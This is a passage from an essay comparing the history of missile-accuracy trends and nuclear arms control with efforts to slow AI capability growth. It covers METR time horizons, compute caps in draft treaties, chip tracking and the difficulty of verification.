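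Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked in the Clinton White House, thought it dangerous to publicise such claims at all. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability" by Lieber and Press* (2017), he warned that the claims would encourage Russian and Chinese planners to assume the worst and launch their missiles on the first warning of an attack.

Lieber and Press also wrote that "weapons will grow even more accurate" and that restraint might bring little benefit, since arms racing seemed nearly inevitable. MacKenzie thought a very similar belief had helped to sustain the original trend. The record of Minuteman III and Trident II since 1990 gives this belief little support. Their argument about sensors and non-nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, because the United States has reasons to improve both for ordinary wars, whatever it decides about nuclear strategy.

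### Whether accuracy can be uninvented

MacKenzie went further than suggesting that accuracy might level off, writing that "accuracy can be uninvented". A guidance system depends on factories, test ranges, people who know how to do the work, and someone who wants the result. He thought that if these disappeared, the ability to make accurate missiles would too, even if the drawings stayed in an archive.

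In 1995 MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to the bomb itself. They based it on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside someone who has it, and which nobody has fully written down. Bomb designers told them that equations and computer programs did not settle whether a design would work. They also needed judgement, which they learned over years, partly by seeing their predictions fail in nuclear tests. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with that judgement would retire, and a later government would have to reinvent much of the work.

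The early Soviet and British bomb programs offer some support for this. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including a diagram. The Soviet Union took just over four more years to explode its copy, in August 1949, although Los Alamos had designed the original in little more than two. Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to develop its bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

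But both countries also had to produce plutonium, which takes years however skilled the designers are, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delays. Both bombs worked on the first attempt. A country that had lost the skill might therefore need only a few years to recover it, and in a disarmed world the first to do so would have a frightening advantage. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the weapons could be reinvented, and called them uninvented only in a qualified sense.

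The ability to make missiles accurate might be easier to lose than the ability to build the bomb, because accuracy depends on getting many small things right. In the Minuteman III programme, for example, engineers who meant only to replace old electronics made the missile less accurate, and their model did not predict this. They found the errors within a few years because the Air Force could still test-fly missiles and employ people who understood the results.

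Other technology has also made some of the old skills less necessary. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier article by Lieber and Press, argues that the gains in accuracy rest on widely available technologies within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. Draper's laboratory had to train its own workers to make gyroscopes, but a navigation engineer today can start with satellite signals and powerful commercial computers. Uninvention now seems more likely to make accuracy slow and expensive to recover than to eliminate it.

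### Sentinel, steerable warheads and the end of New START

The American ICBM industry has lost skills, though no one intended it to. In 2020 the Air Force hired Northrop Grumman to build Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, in a programme it expected to cost $77.7 billion. In January 2024 rising costs pushed the programme past a legal limit that forces a review. Military Times' *US Air Force may keep Minuteman III nukes operating until 2050* (2025) lists the causes the Pentagon found, including an unrealistic schedule, poor systems engineering and an "atrophied" industrial base. In February 2026 GAO reported that software was also behind schedule, according to Defense News' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*.

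The Air Force may therefore keep some of its 400 Minuteman IIIs until 2050, eighty years after the first ones entered service. Officials expect Sentinel to be significantly more capable, but they have not published a figure for its accuracy. The Navy is extending the life of Trident II into the 2040s.

A larger change could come from warheads that steer themselves after release. Most of the errors described in this history matter because an ordinary warhead cannot correct them once it is falling. In 1983 the United States deployed a steerable warhead on the medium-range Pershing II, but it destroyed those missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. In 2006 the Pentagon asked for money to put non-nuclear warheads on Trident II, which would also have needed to steer themselves. Congress refused most of the money, largely because Russia might have mistaken such a missile for a nuclear one. In December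 2019 Russia announced that it had put into service Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle designed mainly to evade missile defences.

American planners now have more Chinese silos to consider. In 2021, analysts using satellite photographs found about 300 under construction. Carr and MacDonald's point that few countries rely on silos is therefore weaker now than it was in 2018.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for sharing telemetry from up to five launches a year, but never limited accuracy. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues note in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) that the two countries have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

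The remaining rules concern advance notice of launches. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia still tell each other before they launch an ICBM or a submarine missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009, and India and Pakistan also have one. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, 145 states have agreed to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined, although China notified the United States and some other countries before it fired an ICBM over the Pacific in 2024.

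Alberque and colleagues find that modest agreements like these have lasted, while more ambitious ones have failed. An American-Russian centre for sharing launch data never opened because of disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. Launches can be mistaken for attacks, as in 1995, when the Russian warning system took a research rocket launched from Norway for a Trident missile. But a government that gives notice of its tests can still fly as many as it likes, and use them to make its missiles as accurate as it can afford.

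## What the missile case suggests about halting AI capability trends

In 1969 Jack Ruina told senators that nobody could stop missile guidance from improving. Many people now say much the same about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI capability trend is a sustained rise in what AI systems can do, as measured by tests or by the length of the tasks they complete. The missile case is a useful guide only if similar factors sustain both trends and AI developers depend on some step, like a flight test, that outsiders could see and limit.

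### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans. In its usual form the curve is

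chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a human needs and β describes how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time must have (*t*/*h*)^β equal to a quarter. If β is 1, its 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works on them. Like a CEP, it is a single number that depends on many assumptions. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people timed on them are new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that might take a new employee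 two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That makes it grow nearly sevenfold a year:

2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9

An earlier set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days, or less than fivefold growth a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses. By May 2026 the best models had outgrown the tests, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a wider set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement.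 For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

A second trend is the rise in computing power used to train leading models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that this computing power doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, or grew four- to fivefold a year. Computing power is an input, like money for gyroscopes, whereas the time horizon measures an output, as the CEP did.

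Some critics doubt that the time horizon describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. Extrapolating METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 27 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out at 12 minutes. The gap falls to about 33-fold when both figures describe the same model. The dispute resembles the one over the polar route in 1980, when critics accepted the test results but doubted that they would apply to a route nobody had tested.

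### Planning by the curve

AI companies and their investors plan around these trends, much as missile officers and chip makers did with theirs. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) reports that the industry expects ever steeper growth in AI's abilities, demand for AI, and the supply of chips, power and data. Investors have staked trillions of dollars on that expectation.

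Data centres take so long to build that companies have little choice but to forecast. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and the computing power behind leading models doubles every six months. A company that wants to keep up when the centre opens has to plan for 16 times (2⁴) as much computing power as leading models use now. If the company expects the trend to continue, it orders the chips that would keep the trend going. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer reasoned the same way when he worked out how fast his machine had to be.

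Investors' optimism could also be partly self-fulfilling. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI capital raises output and shifts income to its owners, who save much of it. Over time their savings lower interest rates, which supports more investment. Such an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. If it starts at the low level, investors who value AI companies correctly will not move it to the high one, but a temporary overvaluation can move it there permanently.

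Prophecies of technological progress can also fail. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argues that AI revenues will not cover the $5 trillion that companies plan to spend on data centres between 2026 and 2030, and that the boom must collapse. In that case AI development might stall for commercial reasons, as the development of supersonic airliners did.

Some people in the industry have gone further and described progress as unstoppable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, using that word in 2021 for the future that technology would soon produce. The paper also finds that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft treats exponential growth as inherent in technology. The historian Henry Adams made a similar prediction in the early 1900s, when he extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded that technological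 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini point out that such beliefs create pressure to be first. MacKenzie thought that belief in inevitability kept opponents of accurate missiles quiet, but in AI it may mainly make developers hurry, since a company that expects someone to build a powerful system anyway may prefer to build it itself. Warnings can have the same effect. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which raced against a German effort that made little progress.

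### Whether progress depends on the belief

AI would probably keep improving even if nobody thought progress was inevitable. More than a billion people use it, and companies have reason to improve a product that their customers want and their rivals are improving too. A smaller CEP wasn't of much use to the Air Force until it had silos to aim at, but almost any business can use a model that writes better software.

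Technical results also matter. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. Investors would presumably pay for progress in either area, so their expectations cannot explain why coding and mathematics have advanced faster.

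The pace has also surprised people who knew the trend well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR revisits forecasts made when the best model METR had measured could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The trend since 2019 implied that this task length would rise to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making the forecasts, the researcher thought the ones for software engineering were much too cautious. If shared expectations set the pace, as MacKenzie thought they did for supercomputers, results should have stayed closer to what people expected.

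AI itself may now be speeding up the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is accelerating research at that company. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the causes multiply one another, AI's contribution is

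2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is the speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's estimates. They now expect that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027.

MacKenzie insisted that technology has no momentum of its own. His point is less obvious for AI, because AI models help to design their successors, which missiles never did. It still holds in one respect, because the models need chips and electricity, and a company has to keep paying for both. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition absent from Ruina's testimony.

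The history of AI also gives MacKenzie some support. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas notes that in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, which Ruina had once run, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". He also suggests that early investment in other approaches may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Institutions therefore influenced when AI advanced. Today, however, commercial demand and competition seem enough to drive progress, and opponents' fatalism adds little to them.

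### Looking for a flight test

Limits on flight tests could have slowed gains in missile accuracy because engineers needed flights to confirm small improvements, could afford only a few flights, and could not hide them. In AI development, the closest candidates for similar limits are training a large model, measuring what it can do, and releasing it. The table compares these steps with a flight test, based on inferences from how each step works.

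| Step | Necessary for progress? | Few? | Costly? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flight test | Yes, to confirm accuracy | Yes, often six to twelve a year | Yes, often over $10 million for the missile | Yes, satellites detect the launch |
| Large training run | Mostly, but models can improve without one | Yes, at the largest scale | Yes, it takes thousands of chips | The building is, but the computation is not |
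| Capability evaluation | Yes, to tell whether a change helped | No, developers can run thousands | No, compared with training | No, unless the developer publishes it |
| Deployment | For revenue and feedback | No, use is continuous | It brings in money | Public release is, but internal use is not |

Capability evaluations look most like flight tests, because both exist to find out how well something works. They would be the worst thing to limit. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model it evaluates, six on each task. In theory these take about a day, though repairs and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. If all the runs were independent, the typical uncertainty in a success rate near one half would be

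√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Runs of the same task tend to give the same result, but even if all six runs always did, the uncertainty would be just under four percentage points. Twenty-five missile flights take years and leave an uncertainty of about nine points in the missile's reliability. AI developers can tell within days whether a small improvement is real, and the building where they run the tests looks the same whatever its computers are doing. A ban on such tests would mostly hurt independent groups such as METR, whose results are among the few that outsiders can see.

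Public releases are easy to see, but a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, and this matters more as AI does more of that research. Such internal use is harder to observe than missile tests were, because the Soviet Union could send ships to collect telemetry from American missiles. Anthropic let METR study its internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing.

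*We can prevent progress* cites the American Food and Drug Administration, which slows the pharmaceutical industry, as evidence that technology can be held back. The agency requires companies to complete long and expensive trials before they can sell a drug, whereas a flight-test ban would have forbidden tests. A law could make AI evaluations slow, costly and visible in the same way by requiring them before release. But it would not affect a model that a company kept for its own researchers unless it also covered internal use.

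Large training runs are the closest match in AI to missile flight tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a leading training run as a fairly visible industrial event, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Most proposals for limiting AI by treaty therefore start with the computing power used in training.

### A cap on training

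Computing power for training is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It would also cap post-training, the further training that modifies an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. According to the draft's notes, it would be better to limit what a model can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits computing power instead. SALT similarly limited launchers rather than accuracy.

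By the notes' estimate, 16 H100s, a widely used type of AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 of them would reach the ban's threshold in about a week. The threshold is therefore strict, since a leading data centre has many thousands of chips.

Enforcing a halt to AI capability trends would take more than satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union verified some treaties from space, while other treaties added declarations, on-site inspections and radar tracking of missile test flights. Radar can detect a missile flight, but nobody can tell from a distance whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

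*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, seven of which include on-site inspectors. In the strictest arrangement it considers, every AI chip sits in a monitored building with tamper-proof cameras. Instruments measure the chips' power use and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it accurately. If doubts remain, the inspectors can switch the chips off.

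New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from these factories could keep them out of secret data centres, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

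### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Existing chips are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI searched public records and satellite images for large AI data centres and found buildings holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could trace far more of them, 15.7 million, to a company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. They still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

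They report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. By the draft treaty's own rate, the time such a site would need to break the ban is

(1,600 / 10,000) × 7 days ≈ 1.1 days

A hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about 11 days to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellites alone could not enforce that cap, because the building would be too small to recognise in satellite images. A secret missile test would have been much easier to spot.

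Detection also gets harder with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount required halves every τ years, a cap that is meant to hold capability constant has to fall as well:

cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ × 2^(−*t*/τ)

If the requirement halves every year, after five years the cap would have to be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 50 chips could perform in a week. Better simulation would have weakened a quota on flight tests in a similar way, but there would still have been rockets to count. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible well before monitoring known ones fails. The draft treaty would let its technical staff adjust the thresholds, but doing so would not make 50 chips easier to find.

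A cap on large training runs would also miss some kinds of progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects much of the danger to come from post-training and from the use of existing models. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run if they have more computing power to reason with when they answer. SALT II had a similar gap, since its limit on new missiles did not cover new software for old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nonetheless favours restricting large runs in some dangerous situations, because even an imprecise limit could slow a race and leave more time for safety work.

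### How much inspection is enough

Even a technically sound verification system has to satisfy governments. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

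He expects attempts at reassurance about AI to create new problems. An inspector who learns enough to rule out a secret training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and how its leading company organises its work. A government that fears this will restrict access. The restrictions leave the other side uncertain, so its politicians demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better software for analysing the data can make matters worse, because it will reveal other secrets as well as cheating.

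So Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without limiting their size. This is closer to the launch notifications that Washington and Moscow still exchange than to a flight-test quota. It could reduce the risk of surprise, but both countries could keep improving their models. It also depends on neither country expecting a small lead to become permanent, since a leading country that did would gain little by warning its rival.

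AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reaches a similar view from the record of arms control. It finds reporting requirements and agreed triggers more practical for AI than deep access to training data and systems. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that rests on industrial inputs such as chips, factories and talent, rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It adds that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up.

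Nobody could count missile accuracy, so the proposals for flight-test limits restricted something that accuracy depended on. Intelligence can't be counted either, as the institute rightly says, but chips can. The weakness of a cap on computing power is that chips and capability are only loosely connected, and the connection gets looser as algorithms improve.

### Companies that want others to stop first

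Several leaders of AI companies have publicly supported slower development, whereas the people who ran missile guidance laboratories did not ask the government to slow them down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

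The lawsuit touches the kind of belief that may matter most in AI. A company that would pause if its rivals did has to guess whether they will. Suppose one of four companies thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that any given rival would stop, and treats the three chances as independent. The chance it gives to all three stopping is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

or about even, although it thinks each of them is likely to. If it needs to be more confident than that, it will carry on, and so will the others if they reason in the same way. They could raise their confidence by talking to one another and agreeing on ways to check. Antitrust law makes such talks risky, so a government that wanted a pause would probably have to permit them or order the pause itself.

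Rival countries have the same problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

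These principles include no cap on training or computing power. If governments adopt them, AI could go on improving at the same rate, much as missiles did under SALT. But the modest nuclear agreements have outlasted the ambitious ones. Disclosure and independent checks would also give outsiders some of the information that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers. Any later limit on capability would need that information.

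### One buyer or a billion users

Maas looked for technologies that people abandoned or never built, and found more than the usual histories suggest. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals, then abandoned the project. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, but nobody built it. Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook, because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace and people later assume it would never have worked. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds nuclear power to the list, and argues that rules can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop a finished technology from spreading.

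But Maas doubts that AI will be as easy to restrain. Technologies were easier to give up when they needed many years of work before anyone could profit from them, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. These conditions apply less to AI. Missile guidance met the first two quite well, but nobody stopped it.

The largest difference between the two cases is who controls the money. In each country, only the government bought long-range missiles, so a single decision could stop a project, as happened with SABRE. AI developers get their money from customers and investors in many countries. If one legislature cut off funding for a particular model, other companies would continue, and the customers would move to them.

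Equipment supply, however, is more concentrated in AI than it was in missile guidance, which would make a halt easier. American guidance work was divided among Draper's laboratory, Autonetics, Northrop, Honeywell and others, while the Soviet Union had its own industry. Nearly every leading AI company depends on the same few makers of chips and memory. A government hoping to halt AI could work through these suppliers, even though there is no single buyer to persuade. This advantage will last only as long as the supply chain stays so concentrated and leading models need so many chips.

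AI also differs from missiles in how much it is used. No country has ever fired a long-range nuclear missile at an enemy, so engineers could learn only from tests, and limiting the tests would have limited what they knew. More than a billion people use AI, and developers could keep learning from that use even if testing were banned. Those users would also notice if progress stopped or a service closed, whereas hardly anyone outside the armed services and their contractors lost anything when the Navy's star tracker was cancelled.

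Civilian use also makes it hard to write a ban. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) contrasts missiles with AI, which has many non-military applications. It thinks an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible but sees some hope for rules on particular uses. Such rules would restrict what people do with capable models without slowing the growth in capability.

Finally, missile accuracy had a natural stopping point, because a warhead that almost always destroys its target silo gains little from landing another ten metres closer. AI has no single target like this, and once a model masters one task, developers can move on to a harder one. Individual customers may still decide that AI is capable enough and ask for reliability instead, as the airlines did with navigation. The gap between 12 minutes and 27 hours in Naam's comparison suggests that many customers would benefit from more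 reliability.
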